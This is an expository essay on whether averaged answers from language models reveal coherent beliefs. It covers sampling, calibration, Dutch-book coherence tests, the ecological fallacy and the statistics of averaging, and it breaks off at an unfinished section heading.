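# Do averaged answers from a language model show that it has coherent beliefs?

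## The inference from averaged answers to beliefs

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has learned from a very large body of text to continue the text it is given. It may answer "yes" to a question on one run and "no" on the next, so researchers who want to know what a model believes or prefers often ask the same question many times and average the answers. The averages may match how often events actually happen, change with new evidence roughly as Bayes's rule (the standard formula for revising a probability) requires, or fit a utility function, which puts the worth of every outcome on a single scale. It is easy to conclude from such orderly averages that the model has coherent beliefs or goals.

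Whether we can infer beliefs from averaged answers depends on what produces the individual answers and what the averaging discards. Here, a *sample* is one answer that a model generates to one prompt, which is the text it receives. An *aggregate* is any statistic over many samples, such as a mean, a majority vote or a fitted curve.

### How one prompt yields different answers

Models handle text in tokens, chunks that may be whole words or pieces of words. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, puts the usual vocabulary at 50 to 200 thousand of them. Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

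pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is the *temperature*, a positive number that whoever runs the model can usually choose. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities and appends it to the text. The model computes new scores for the next position, and the process repeats until the answer ends.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service program with four possible next tokens, scored 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1, the top token ("look up the order") has a probability of 0.637, and the others have 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. With the same scores, a temperature of 0.5 raises the top token's probability to 0.869, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.453. As the temperature approaches zero, that probability approaches 1. Greedy decoding always picks the highest-scoring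 token, so it involves no random draw. Because each drawn token becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next one, a small early difference can lead to a very different answer. Hydari and Iqbal add that numerical details of the servers can also shift the probabilities slightly, so two identical requests may produce different answers for reasons unrelated to the draw.

How often a model gives an answer depends partly on the sampling temperature, which matters to anyone who infers a belief from that frequency. If a question has only two possible answers and "yes" has a probability of 0.70 at a temperature of 1, the same scores give about 0.84 at a temperature of 0.5 and about 0.60 at a temperature of 2, and greedy decoding gives "yes" every time. Researchers can't always control the temperature. When Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested fifteen models in *Dutch Books for Language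 Models*, the services supplying the GPT-5.6 and Claude models did not accept a temperature setting.

### Three quantities called a model's probability

People use "the model's probability" for three things. The *token probability* is the number that softmax assigns to a token such as "yes" at the point where the answer begins. The *sample frequency* is the share of samples that give a particular answer. The *stated probability* is the number that the model writes when someone asks how likely something is.

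When one-word answers are sampled at a temperature of 1 with no other filtering, an answer's frequency converges to its token probability as samples accumulate, so both measure the same quantity. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), a study of which entities models treat as real, found a correlation of 0.974 between a measure based on token probabilities and one based on sampled answers, although sampling made the differences look sharper. The two measures are less closely related when the model writes out reasoning first, because the token probability of the final "yes" depends on the particular reasoning before it, whereas the frequency averages over many different pieces of reasoning.

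A token probability also needs interpretation before it can count as a degree of belief, because it attaches to a word and not to a claim about the world. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) propose asking the model "Is it the case that p?" and dividing the total probability of all the ways of assenting by the total probability of all the ways of assenting or dissenting. If assent has probability 0.56, dissent 0.24 and evasive replies 0.20, the degree of belief is 0.56/(0.56 + 0.24), or 0.70.

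The probabilities a model states can differ from the frequencies of its answers. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, describe models that are told a coin lands heads with probability 0.7, repeat the figure correctly, and then fail to produce heads at that rate. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) reports the same gap for Llama-3.1-70B, which was good at judging whether a set of 100 flips fitted a given bias but poor at generating flips that did. In *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025), however, larger models generally sampled well, in some cases closer to the target than a true random sampler. Failing to imitate a coin is weak evidence about belief, since people who know the odds are bad at it too. But it does mean that the frequency of a model's answers cannot simply be used in place of the probability it states.

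It is unsettled whether a model's stated confidence or its token probabilities better track the truth. A review by Steyvers and Peters, cited in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), found stated confidence less reliable and more prone to overconfidence. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists studies supporting each measure and shows that which one does better can depend on how they are compared, even for the same answer.

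### Calibration and coherence

*Calibration* is agreement between probabilities and outcomes. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. *Coherence* is agreement among judgments, whether or not they are accurate. For probabilities, coherence means obeying three rules. No probability is below zero. A claim that must be true has probability 1. When two claims cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. The probabilities of a claim and its negation must therefore add up to 1.

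The classic argument for following these rules, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, treats a degree of belief as a price. Someone who gives 0.51 to a claim and 0.51 to its negation should be willing to pay 51 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the claim is true, and 51 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it is false. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the buyer spends $1.02 to receive $1 and loses two cents whatever happens. This example comes from a supplement in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a *Dutch book*. Prices allow one whenever they break the rules and, with suitable limits on the bets, only then. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* notes limits on what this proves, since nobody has to bet, and a bookmaker who took the wrong side would hand the incoherent person a sure gain.

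The sure loss is more useful for measuring incoherence than for deterring it, and Andrews and Sarkar use it as a measure. They asked models for the probability that a stock's next return would fall in various ranges, then computed the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked. In one case, a model gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two adjoining ranges but 0.8167 to the two combined, although the parts add up to only 0.7833. A bettor who buys the two parts and sells the whole, with a third of the dollar on each of the three bets, is guaranteed a profit of about 1.1 cents.

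Forecasts can be perfectly calibrated without being coherent. If it rains in a town on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, despite having no idea which days will be wet. The same forecaster might use a barometer to give a separate chance of a *dry* day, saying 90% on half the mornings and 50% on the other half. If dry weather follows 90% and 50% of the time, respectively, these forecasts are perfectly calibrated too. But the chances of rain and no rain add up to 120% on half the mornings and 80% on the other half. Over a year, the two averages add up to exactly 100%, so averaging hides the contradiction.

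Coherent beliefs can still be poorly calibrated. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a 100% chance and dry weather a 0% chance before every dry day, and the reverse before every wet day. These forecasts break no rule of probability, but they are always wrong. Andrews and Sarkar make the same point with the example of someone who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

Real models can differ greatly in coherence while being almost equally accurate. In Andrews and Sarkar's test of fifteen models, the guaranteed profit varied about a hundredfold between the most and least coherent. The models' Brier scores (the average squared gap between probability and outcome, so lower is better) all lay between 0.197 and 0.216. The more coherent models did tend to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, so a model's coherence is some evidence of its accuracy.

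Some of a model's apparent incoherence also comes from how its probabilities are measured. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) gave Qwen3.8-27B 160 items, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applies. For each label, they asked the model whether the label was right and, separately, whether it was not. With token probabilities, the sum of the two answers differed from 1 by 0.293 on average, and the model in effect answered "no" to both the statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. With the probabilities the model stated, the average difference was 0.122, and the errors leaned towards accepting both.

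### The premises of the inference

A working definition of a coherent belief is a state that stays the same across equivalent questions, fits with the system's other answers and guides its choices. Philosophers disagree about whether anything more is necessary. Wilder, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in an online essay that it is useful to attribute beliefs to a system when its behaviour is coherent enough for an observer to infer what it will do next from what it believes. Predictability alone is not enough, since a clock is predictable. A system can also meet some parts of the definition but not others. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) points out that a decision maker may truthfully hold probabilities that do not quite obey the rules of probability.

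With that definition, the inference runs as follows.

1. The aggregate of a model's answers is orderly: calibrated, Bayesian or consistent with a utility function.
2. The best explanation of an orderly aggregate is an orderly state behind the single answers.
3. So the model has coherent beliefs or goals.

Measurement can determine whether a model's averaged answers are orderly. Researchers can compare average predictions with Bayes's rule, run the Dutch-book tests, or fit utility functions to thousands of forced choices. These functions usually let each option's value vary around a fixed mean.

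The inference depends mostly on the claim about the best explanation, and a better-looking average does little to support that claim. The relevant evidence is how single answers relate to one another. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) observe that how often a model gives some response cannot show whether it has a stable trait or switches between incompatible characters from sample to sample. They asked each model 175 questions, 20 times each, and sorted the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. They also warn against inferring incoherence from varied answers alone, since these may come from an ambiguous question, or from indifference, where the model has no preference and something irrelevant settles the choice.

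*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) provides evidence for an orderly state. They asked models for 16 different outputs about each case, including probabilities, bets and yes-or-no decisions. They inferred a single number per case from some of the outputs and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ordered the held-out answers correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time. An average over one question could not have shown this, because the test relates different answers about the same case to each other.

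The conclusion also assumes that the belief belongs to "the model". Smolin and Wilder had two models write several independent pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each. About half the variation in the stated probabilities was associated with which piece of reasoning preceded them. Some beliefs may therefore belong to an *instance*, meaning the model's weights (its learned numbers) together with one particular text, rather than to the weights alone.

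### Three systems with the same average

Suppose researchers ask three systems 100 times each how likely a bridge is to open this year. Each prompt lists the options "yes" and "no", with "yes" first in 70 of the 100 prompts. A steady system answers 0.7 every time. A split system answers 1.0 in 70 samples and 0.0 in the other 30, regardless of the order. An order-bound system answers 1.0 when "yes" comes first and 0.0 when "no" does. The average probability is 0.70 for all three systems.

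Checking the averages against events does not distinguish the three systems. Over many such questions, 70% of which turn out "yes", all three averages are perfectly calibrated and have a Brier score of 0.21. The steady system's single answers also score 0.21, but those of the other two score 0.42, because these systems answer with complete certainty and are wrong 42% of the time.

| Measurement | Steady | Split | Order-bound |
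|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probability of "yes" | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Standard deviation of single answers | 0 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Mean when "yes" comes first | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Mean when "yes" comes second | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Mean for "Will it stay closed?", same order of options | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Runs that go on to pay 80 cents for a dollar ticket on the bridge opening | 0% | 70% | 70% |

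The spread of the single answers identifies the steady system. Reporting the two orders separately then distinguishes the split system from the order-bound one. Balancing the orders would not distinguish them, because a system that gives "yes" 90% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second still averages 70%. Real models do respond to order. When *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) had models pick at random from "left, right, up, down, fire", they leaned towards "up". When "up" and "down" came first instead, they leaned towards "left" and "right".

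When the question is reversed to ask whether the bridge will stay closed, the order-bound system is inconsistent even in its averages, which add up to 1.40 across the two questions. The split system's averages still add up to 1, but its separate runs often conflict. In 42% of pairs made of one run from each question, it either affirms both that the bridge will open and that it will stay closed, or denies both. The ticket tests whether the averaged number guides a choice. It is worth 70 cents to a buyer who actually believes the probability is 0.7, so the steady system should turn it down at 80 cents.

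A model that gives the same answer every time has shown only that it repeats itself, since it might answer 0.7 to any question. GPT-OSS-120B, the model that Andrews and Sarkar studied most closely, gave the same probability on all five passes for 95% of their questions. But for 48 of the 100 stock-and-date combinations they tried, its probabilities for related events were inconsistent enough that a bettor could have used them to guarantee a profit of at least a tenth of a cent per dollar.

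## The ecological fallacy and what group figures leave undetermined

The steady, split and order-bound systems produce the same average from very different single answers. Social scientists faced this problem long before language models existed, because census tables and election returns often give figures for districts but not for the people in them. The *ecological fallacy* is the mistake of assuming that a relationship among groups also holds among the individuals in them. ("Ecological" refers to the areas, such as counties or states, that usually form the groups.) *Individuals are not small groups, II* (Kurz, 2019) stresses that this is a mistake even for the people whose data went into the group result. Hubert and Wainer, in an article quoted in *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics* (2011), trace the name to Selvin in 1958 and the idea at least as far back as the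 psychologist E. L. Thorndike in 1939.

### Robinson's census correlations

The classic demonstration is the sociologist W. S. Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), which used 1930 US census data on race and literacy for everyone aged ten and over. Across the Census Bureau's nine divisions of the country, the percentage of Black residents and the percentage of illiterate residents had a correlation of 0.946. Across individuals, the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was only 0.203. About 16% of Black people and 3% of white people could not read and write, so the individual correlation was also positive. But someone who saw only the divisional figures might conclude that race almost determined literacy, when about 84% of Black people were literate.

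In Robinson's other example, even the sign of the correlation changes. About 10% of foreign-born people were illiterate, compared with 3% of native-born people, which gives a correlation of +0.118 between being foreign-born and being illiterate across individuals. Across the nine divisions the correlation was −0.619, and across the 48 states it was −0.526. Immigrants tended to settle where the native-born were unusually literate, so regions with more immigrants tended to have higher literacy rates.

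Robinson also worked out how the two kinds of correlation are related. Rearranged, his formula is

r = η₁η₂ · r(between) + √(1 − η₁²) · √(1 − η₂²) · r(within)

Here r is the correlation across all individuals, r(between) is the correlation across group averages, weighted by group size, and r(within) is the average correlation among individuals in the same group. The squares η₁² and η₂² are the shares of the variation in each property that lie between groups. Suppose that 4% of the variation in both properties lies between areas, that the area averages correlate at 0.95, and that people within an area correlate at 0.17. The correlation across individuals is then only 0.04 × 0.95 + 0.96 × 0.17, or about 0.20, because the correlation across area averages has a weight of just 4%.

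Group correlations are usually higher than individual ones because individual differences cancel out within a large group, leaving mostly what its members have in common. Larger groups tend to strengthen the effect. Robinson's correlation between race and illiteracy was 0.773 across states and rose to 0.946 when he merged the states into divisions.

The result also depends on where the boundaries between groups fall. Huang (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Scale*, simulated a map on which two quantities had a correlation of 0.35 across points. Huang sorted the same 400 small units into 20 connected zones in different ways, and the correlation across zones ranged from −0.95 to +1.00. Researchers also draw boundaries when they sort prompts by topic or difficulty before averaging a model's answers. If they choose the categories after seeing the answers, a strong correlation between the category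 averages may be an artefact of that choice.

### What the totals allow

Robinson traced the problem to the fact that the row and column totals of a two-by-two table do not determine the numbers inside it. New England had 76,000 Black residents and 244,000 illiterate residents in a population of 6.7 million. With those totals, the number of people who were both Black and illiterate could have been anything from zero to 76,000, and the census counted 4,000.

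In 1953 Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis published a general method for finding such limits. If a share *a* of a group has one property and a share *b* has another, the share *s* that has both must satisfy

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ s ≤ min(a, b)

The overlap cannot be larger than the smaller of the two shares. If the shares add up to more than the whole group, at least the excess must overlap. Huang uses an example of three equal zones to show how loose these limits can be. The zones' averages lie exactly on a rising line, so they correlate at +1, yet the correlation across individuals could be anywhere from −0.33 to +0.87.

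The same arithmetic applies to a language model. A model might answer "yes" to "Will A happen?" in 70% of samples and "yes" to "Will A fail to happen?" in 30%, and otherwise answer "no". These totals are coherent. But if each answer to one question is paired with an answer to the other, a pair is contradictory when both answers are the same. By the Duncan–Davis formula, the share of pairs with two yeses, s, lies between 0 and 30%. The share with two noes is 1 − 0.7 − 0.3 + s, which is also s, so the share of contradictory pairs is 2s, which can be anywhere from 0 to 60%.

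| How the answers pair | Yes, yes | Yes, no | No, yes | No, no | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As consistently as possible | 0% | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Independently | 21% | 49% | 9% | 21% | 42% |
| As inconsistently as possible | 30% | 40% | 0% | 30% | 60% |

If a model says "yes" to a question at rate a and to its negation at rate b, the share of contradictory pairs of answers lies between |a + b − 1| and 1 − |a − b|. Rates that don't add up to 100% therefore prove that some answers conflict. If both rates were 70%, at least 40% of pairs would be contradictory, however the answers were matched. Rates that do add up to 100% are compatible with no conflicts, but don't rule them out. They are most informative when the answers are nearly unanimous. With rates of 99% and 1%, at most 2% of pairs can conflict, while with two rates of 50%, the share can be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

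Asking the two questions in separate calls does not narrow the range. A model carries nothing over from one call to the next, so the answers are independent, and pairing them without regard to content gives about 42% contradictory pairs, as it did for the split system. This is also how often two users would get incompatible answers if each asked one of the questions. But the figure can be calculated from the two totals, so collecting more pairs of this kind adds no information.

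Separate calls don't show how the model would answer both questions in one conversation, where its first answer is part of the text from which it produces the second. The model might then always answer consistently, even though separate calls conflict 42% of the time. It might also change how often it says "yes" to the second question, in which case the range of 0 to 60% would no longer apply. For example, a model that simply repeated its first answer would contradict itself every time. Researchers can find out only by asking both questions in one conversation, which measures something slightly different from the answers to each question alone.

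### Assumptions that get from groups to individuals

Election researchers cannot question the same voter twice, because the ballot is secret. They have to combine the totals with assumptions. King, Rosen and Tanner (2004), in *Information in Ecological Inference*, describe the main methods, starting with a regression that Leo Goodman proposed in 1953. Suppose we want to know how many men and women voted, but have only each district's turnout and its share of men. Turnout must equal

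t = x · m + (1 − x) · w

where *x* is the share of men, *m* is turnout among men and *w* is turnout among women. Goodman's method fits a straight line to turnout and the share of men across many districts. Extending the line to a district with only men gives an estimate of men's turnout, and extending it to a district with only women gives an estimate of women's. The estimates are trustworthy only if *m* and *w* are unrelated to *x*. Men in mostly male districts, for example, must on average vote at the same rate as men elsewhere.

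Gnaldi, Tomaselli and Forcina (2015), in *Ecological fallacy and covariates*, give an example of what happens when this assumption fails. At one polling station, 20% of the electorate are men and turnout is 70%. At another, 60% are men and turnout is 40%. A straight line through these two points gives an estimated turnout of 10% among men and 85% among women. But men vote at a higher rate than women at both stations, 75% against 69% at the first and 50% against 25% at the second. The line slopes downward because both sexes vote less at the station with more men. This problem can't be detected from the group data, because a fitted regression always leaves errors that are uncorrelated with the group shares, whether or not the assumption is true.

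*The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (Kuriwaki and McCartan, 2026) discusses a real example from the 1968 presidential election. In North Carolina, the segregationist candidate George Wallace won more votes in counties with larger Black populations. Yet in a survey of the former Confederate states, only 0.3% of Black voters said they had voted for him. His extra support came from white voters, who favoured him more strongly where more of their neighbours were Black.

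Gary King's method, published in 1997, combines Goodman's approach with the Duncan–Davis bounds. A district's totals confine the two groups' unknown rates to a line of possible pairs, since a higher rate for one group requires a lower rate for the other. This can narrow a rate considerably. In one precinct that was 88% Black, for example, the bounds confined Black turnout to between 7% and 21%, though white turnout could still be anything. The method then uses the other districts to estimate where on its line each district falls. In its simplest version, it assumes that the pairs of rates form a single cluster, that districts do not influence one another once their composition is taken into account, and that the rates are independent of the districts' composition. King and colleagues call the last assumption by far the most critical.

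Kuriwaki and McCartan show that this is essentially the same as Goodman's assumption, and that the added statistical modeling does not remove the need for it. They also checked several methods against records where the true answers are known. In North Carolina's voter files, the share of registered Democrats was 54 percentage points higher among Black voters than among white voters. King's method estimated the gap at 72 points.

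Their other test, on anonymous ballots from 2020, is closer to the problem of contradictory answers, because it concerns how the same person voted in two races. The methods tended to underestimate how many people voted for one party for president and the other for the House of Representatives, so voters looked more consistent in the estimates than they were on their ballots. In part of one Wisconsin district, 16% of Joe Biden's voters chose the Republican candidate for the House, but a regression on precinct totals estimated 9%. The same regression estimated that 102% of Donald Trump's voters had chosen that candidate.

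Unlike researchers who study secret ballots, those who study language models can keep every answer and ask several questions in one run, so they rarely need to estimate from totals what they could observe directly.

### Averages over people and over time

Psychologists faced a similar problem with learning curves, which William Estes examined in "The Problem of Inference from Curves Based on Group Data" (1956). Many experiments had found that a group's performance improved smoothly with practice. That curve could come from people who each improve smoothly, or from people who each learn all at once but at different times. Suppose that 100 people each have a 20% chance of learning a rule all at once on any trial, and never forget it afterwards. On average, 20 of them know it after one trial, 36 after two, 49 after three and 59 after four, so the group's curve rises smoothly.

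Averaging can produce a shape that no individual has. *Power laws of learning and forgetting* describes simulations by R. B. Anderson in which individuals improved along exponential curves, at a constant relative rate, but their average looked like a power function, in which that rate falls over time. Averaging individual curves of several other shapes gave similar results.

Estes still saw a use for averages in testing theories. A precise theory about individuals predicts a particular average curve, so the average can refute the theory even if it cannot single out the right one. To choose between theories that predict the same curve, researchers have to look at single responses. If people learn all at once, for example, their success rate should stay flat until their last error. *A fundamental property of all or none models* reports such tests on seven experiments with children, adults and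 rats. The results largely supported sudden learning, although some curves before the last error were not flat.

The same ambiguity arises when a language model's average forecast rises smoothly as a prompt supplies more evidence. The forecast may rise gradually in every sample, or it may jump from "no" to "yes" at a different point in each one. Human predictions that look Bayesian in aggregate are ambiguous in the same way.

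Peter Molenaar broadened the argument in 2004 with the concept of *ergodicity*, which comes from physics. A process is ergodic if statistics across many individuals at one moment match those from one individual over a long time. This requires everyone to follow the same statistical pattern, and the pattern to stay the same over time. Molenaar argued that people rarely meet these conditions. For example, people who type faster tend to make fewer mistakes because they are more skilled, but any one of them will make more mistakes by speeding up.

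Aaron Fisher, John Medaglia and Bertus Jeronimus tested how much this matters in "Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research" (2018). They took six datasets with repeated measurements of the same people and compared variation between people with variation within each person over time, using equal numbers of people and measurements. The averages agreed to some extent, but the variance around them was two to four times larger within individuals than within groups, so individuals were less predictable than the group results suggested. Janne Adolf and Eiko Fried replied that ergodicity guarantees that group results carry over to individuals, but that a particular result may carry over even when the whole process is not ergodic.

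### How far samples resemble people

Samples from one fixed prompt differ from a population of people. In a town where 70% of adults vote, some may always vote and others never. But as long as a model's weights and settings stay the same, every call starts from the same state and draws from the same probability distribution. If the model gives the one-word answer "yes" 70% of the time, each call has a 70% chance of producing it, and the calls that produce "yes" don't differ from the others before the answer is drawn.

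For one-word answers to one prompt, the group figure therefore describes each member, and Robinson's objection does not apply. Molenaar's doesn't apply either, because a thousand calls made today estimate the same frequency as a thousand spread over a month, unless the provider changes the model in between. The frequency may still not be a degree of belief, but that is a separate problem from the ecological fallacy.

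When the model reasons before answering, its first few sentences can divide the samples into groups that differ systematically. For example, a frequency of 70% might arise because the reasoning makes "yes" 98% likely in about seven runs out of ten and 5% likely in the rest. The probability of "yes" is then 70% before a run starts, but either 98% or 5% when the model is about to answer. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that such differences between groups can be large.

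The fallacy also arises when researchers average over personas. A *persona* is a character that a model can produce, with its own views and manner. Suppose half of the prompts bring out a cautious persona that gives a medical treatment a 10% chance of working, and the other half bring out an enthusiastic one that gives it 90%. The average is 50%, an estimate that neither persona gives. The answers form two clusters, but the simplest version of King's method assumes there is only one.

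Averaging across different prompts carries the risk that Robinson described. A model might state high probabilities and accept many bets on questions about sport, but state low probabilities and accept few bets on questions about war. Across the two topics, the average probability and the share of bets accepted would be perfectly correlated. Within each topic, however, the bets could be unrelated to the probabilities, and a researcher who saw only the averages would wrongly conclude that the model acts on its forecasts.

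### Simulated Europeans

Something close to this happened when Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, used language models to simulate people who had taken the European Social Survey. Wang described 685 real respondents in each of the survey's 30 countries to a model, giving details such as age, education, income and political leaning, and had it answer 42 of the survey's questions as each person would. The two models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, have only 7 and 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better. The figures below are for Qwen, the stronger of the two, answering in the first person.

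The model ranked countries moderately well when given their names. When Wang told it only a respondent's sex and age, its country averages were unrelated to the real ones, with a median correlation of −0.03 across questions. Adding the country's name raised the median correlation to 0.52. The name alone also gave 0.52, and none of the further details Wang tried consistently improved the result.

The model could barely predict how people within a country differed in their answers. The median correlation between a simulated person's answers and the real person's was 0.028. A simple regression on five demographic facts reached 0.210, so better predictions were possible. When Wang reran the simulation, random differences between runs accounted for 95% of the variation among the model's answers within a country. Asking about the same person twice therefore changed the answer almost as much as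 asking about someone else from the same country.

Even the figures for countries depended on how Wang grouped them. Pooling all questions and countries gave a correlation of 0.822, mostly because the questions used scales of different lengths. The median correlation for individual questions was 0.443, and on 11 of the 42 the model ranked the countries backwards. On most of those, a higher number meant less of what the question asked about, and the prompt did not explain the scale. Labeling the ends of the scale in words largely fixed the problem, so the reversed rankings came mainly from the format, not from what the model associated with each country.

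How well the model reproduced a country's average answers also did not indicate how well it predicted individuals there. Wang ranked the countries on each measure, and the two rankings put 232 of the 435 possible pairs of countries in opposite orders. For example, the model matched Switzerland's averages better than Israel's (correlations of 0.91 and 0.75) but predicted individuals better in Israel than in Switzerland (0.077 against 0.014).

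## What averaging removes and what it leaves

Averaging a model's answers tends to make them more accurate and can remove contradictions between them. Much of this improvement comes from arithmetic and would occur whatever produced the answers, so neither effect alone shows that the average has uncovered what the model really believes.

### The squared-error identity

Suppose a model gives N answers, p₁ to p_N, to a question whose correct value is y. For a forecast, y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If p̄ is the average answer, the error of each answer has two parts, the error of the average and the answer's own distance from the average:

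pᵢ − y = (p̄ − y) + (pᵢ − p̄)

Squaring the right-hand side gives the two squares plus a cross term, 2(p̄ − y)(pᵢ − p̄). Distances from an average add up to zero, so the cross terms cancel over the N answers. This leaves

(1/N) Σ (pᵢ − y)² = (p̄ − y)² + (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − p̄)²

The mean squared error of the single answers equals the squared error of their average plus the variance among them. Since variance can't be negative, the average's squared error is never larger than the mean for single answers. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) credits this identity to Krogh and Vedelsby (1994). Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, write it out for language models' forecasts and note that it extends to other scores, including log loss.

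Suppose three samples give probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 to an event that then happens. Their squared errors are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.36, which average about 0.207. The average answer, 0.6, has a squared error of 0.16. The difference, about 0.047, is the variance of the three answers. The first sample did better than the average answer, but nobody could have known in advance that it would.

Averaging also reduces the error of a random-number generator. If it draws probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1, the expected squared error of a single draw is 1/3 on any yes-or-no question. The average of many draws is close to 0.5, which has a squared error of 1/4. Averaging therefore removes a quarter of the error, although the draws contain no information about the question.

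The split system from the bridge example, which answered 1.0 in 70 samples and 0.0 in 30, improves even more. Averaging lowers its Brier score from 0.42 to 0.21, and this drop of 0.21 equals the variance among its answers. The steady system doesn't improve, because its answers never vary. The size of the improvement therefore measures how much the samples disagree, so a large improvement isn't evidence that they express a common belief.

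Majority votes don't come with the same guarantee. If 40% of samples give the right answer and 60% give the same wrong one, a vote over many samples will almost always be wrong, while a single sample is right 40% of the time. In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), Fortuna and Bertalanič show that as samples are added, the accuracy of voting approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct. They tested 13 models on mathematics and science questions. On one set of school mathematics problems, a single sample was right 34% of the time, and at least one of 30 samples was right on 54% of the problems. But when the models answered before explaining, voting closed almost none of that gap.

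### Noise shrinks and shared bias stays

How much averaging helps as samples accumulate depends on the kind of error. Suppose each answer is the correct value plus a bias b, which all the answers share, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of σ. The variances of independent errors add up, so the sum of N answers has a variance of Nσ². Dividing the sum by N divides its variance by N², which leaves σ²/N. The noise in the average therefore has a standard deviation of σ/√N, and the expected squared error of the average is

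b² + σ²/N

With a bias of 0.10 and noise of 0.20, the typical error (the square root of this quantity) is about 0.22 for one sample, 0.11 for 25 samples and 0.10 for 10,000. Halving the noise in the average takes four times as many samples, and taking more samples doesn't reduce the bias.

Evaluators can share part of a bias without sharing all of it. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the example of twelve evaluators trained so similarly that their biases have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging their judgments cuts the noise to 0.29 of one evaluator's. But it leaves almost all of the bias, reducing it only about as much as averaging 1.1 evaluators with independent biases would.

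Repeated answers from one model can be even more alike. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers from 15 models to 529 questions about quantities that people can only estimate. They measured errors in powers of ten and split each one into the model's average error on that question and the answer's deviation from that average. The deviations were independent, as the argument for averaging requires. But for the median model, the average error on each question accounted for 91% of the variation in errors. Averaging 30 answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7%, compared with the 74 to 79% expected if the answers had varied as much but centred on the truth.

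These models had between 3 and 72 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to the strongest current models. The researchers also sampled mostly at a temperature of 0.4, which limits the noise, although raising the temperature to 1.0 changed the error of averaged answers by only about 1%. Letting samples see one another's answers and revise their own over three rounds reduced the disagreement within groups by 93% but left the shared error almost unchanged.

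A shared error is compatible with belief, since a person with a firm but mistaken belief repeats the same mistake. In this study, a model's samples agreed far more closely with one another than with the truth. But the errors in single answers from different models also correlated, at 0.59. Some of the shared error may therefore come from the questions, or from text that many models learned from, rather than from anything particular to one model.

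Averaging across models can remove some of the bias they don't share. Aitchison and colleagues looked for the best combination of five forecasts on 113 yes-or-no questions about events in 2025, taking at most three from any of five models. The best combination used two forecasts from a model trained specially for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Excluding Grok 4 reduced accuracy most, although it ranked only third on its own, because its forecasts were the least similar to the others'. The test was small, and Aitchison and colleagues treat the exact differences as only indicative. Even an accurate average over several models can't be read as the belief of any one of them.

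### Contradictions that cancel and contradictions that remain

Averaging affects coherence much as it affects accuracy. Suppose two models each state probabilities for a claim A and its negation in four runs.

| Run | Model 1: A | Model 1: not A | Sum | Model 2: A | Model 2: not A | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.20 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
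| 3 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 1.10 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.10 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 1.10 |

Neither model gives a coherent pair of answers in any run, but the first model's averaged answers are coherent. The sum of two averages equals the average of the sums, so the averaged pair violates coherence by the mean of the violations in the single runs. The first model's violations are +0.20, −0.20, +0.10 and −0.10, which average to zero. The second model's violations are all +0.10, so its averaged pair is also off by +0.10.

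The first model's violations are *sampling noise*, which shrinks as researchers average more samples. The second model shows *persistent incoherence*, a violation that remains however many samples or wordings they average. Readers who see only the averages can detect the second model's problem but not the first one's. If a model has both a persistent violation of 0.10 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.15, averaging 100 samples reduces the standard deviation to 0.015 and leaves the persistent violation at 0.10.

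### Averaging coherent answers

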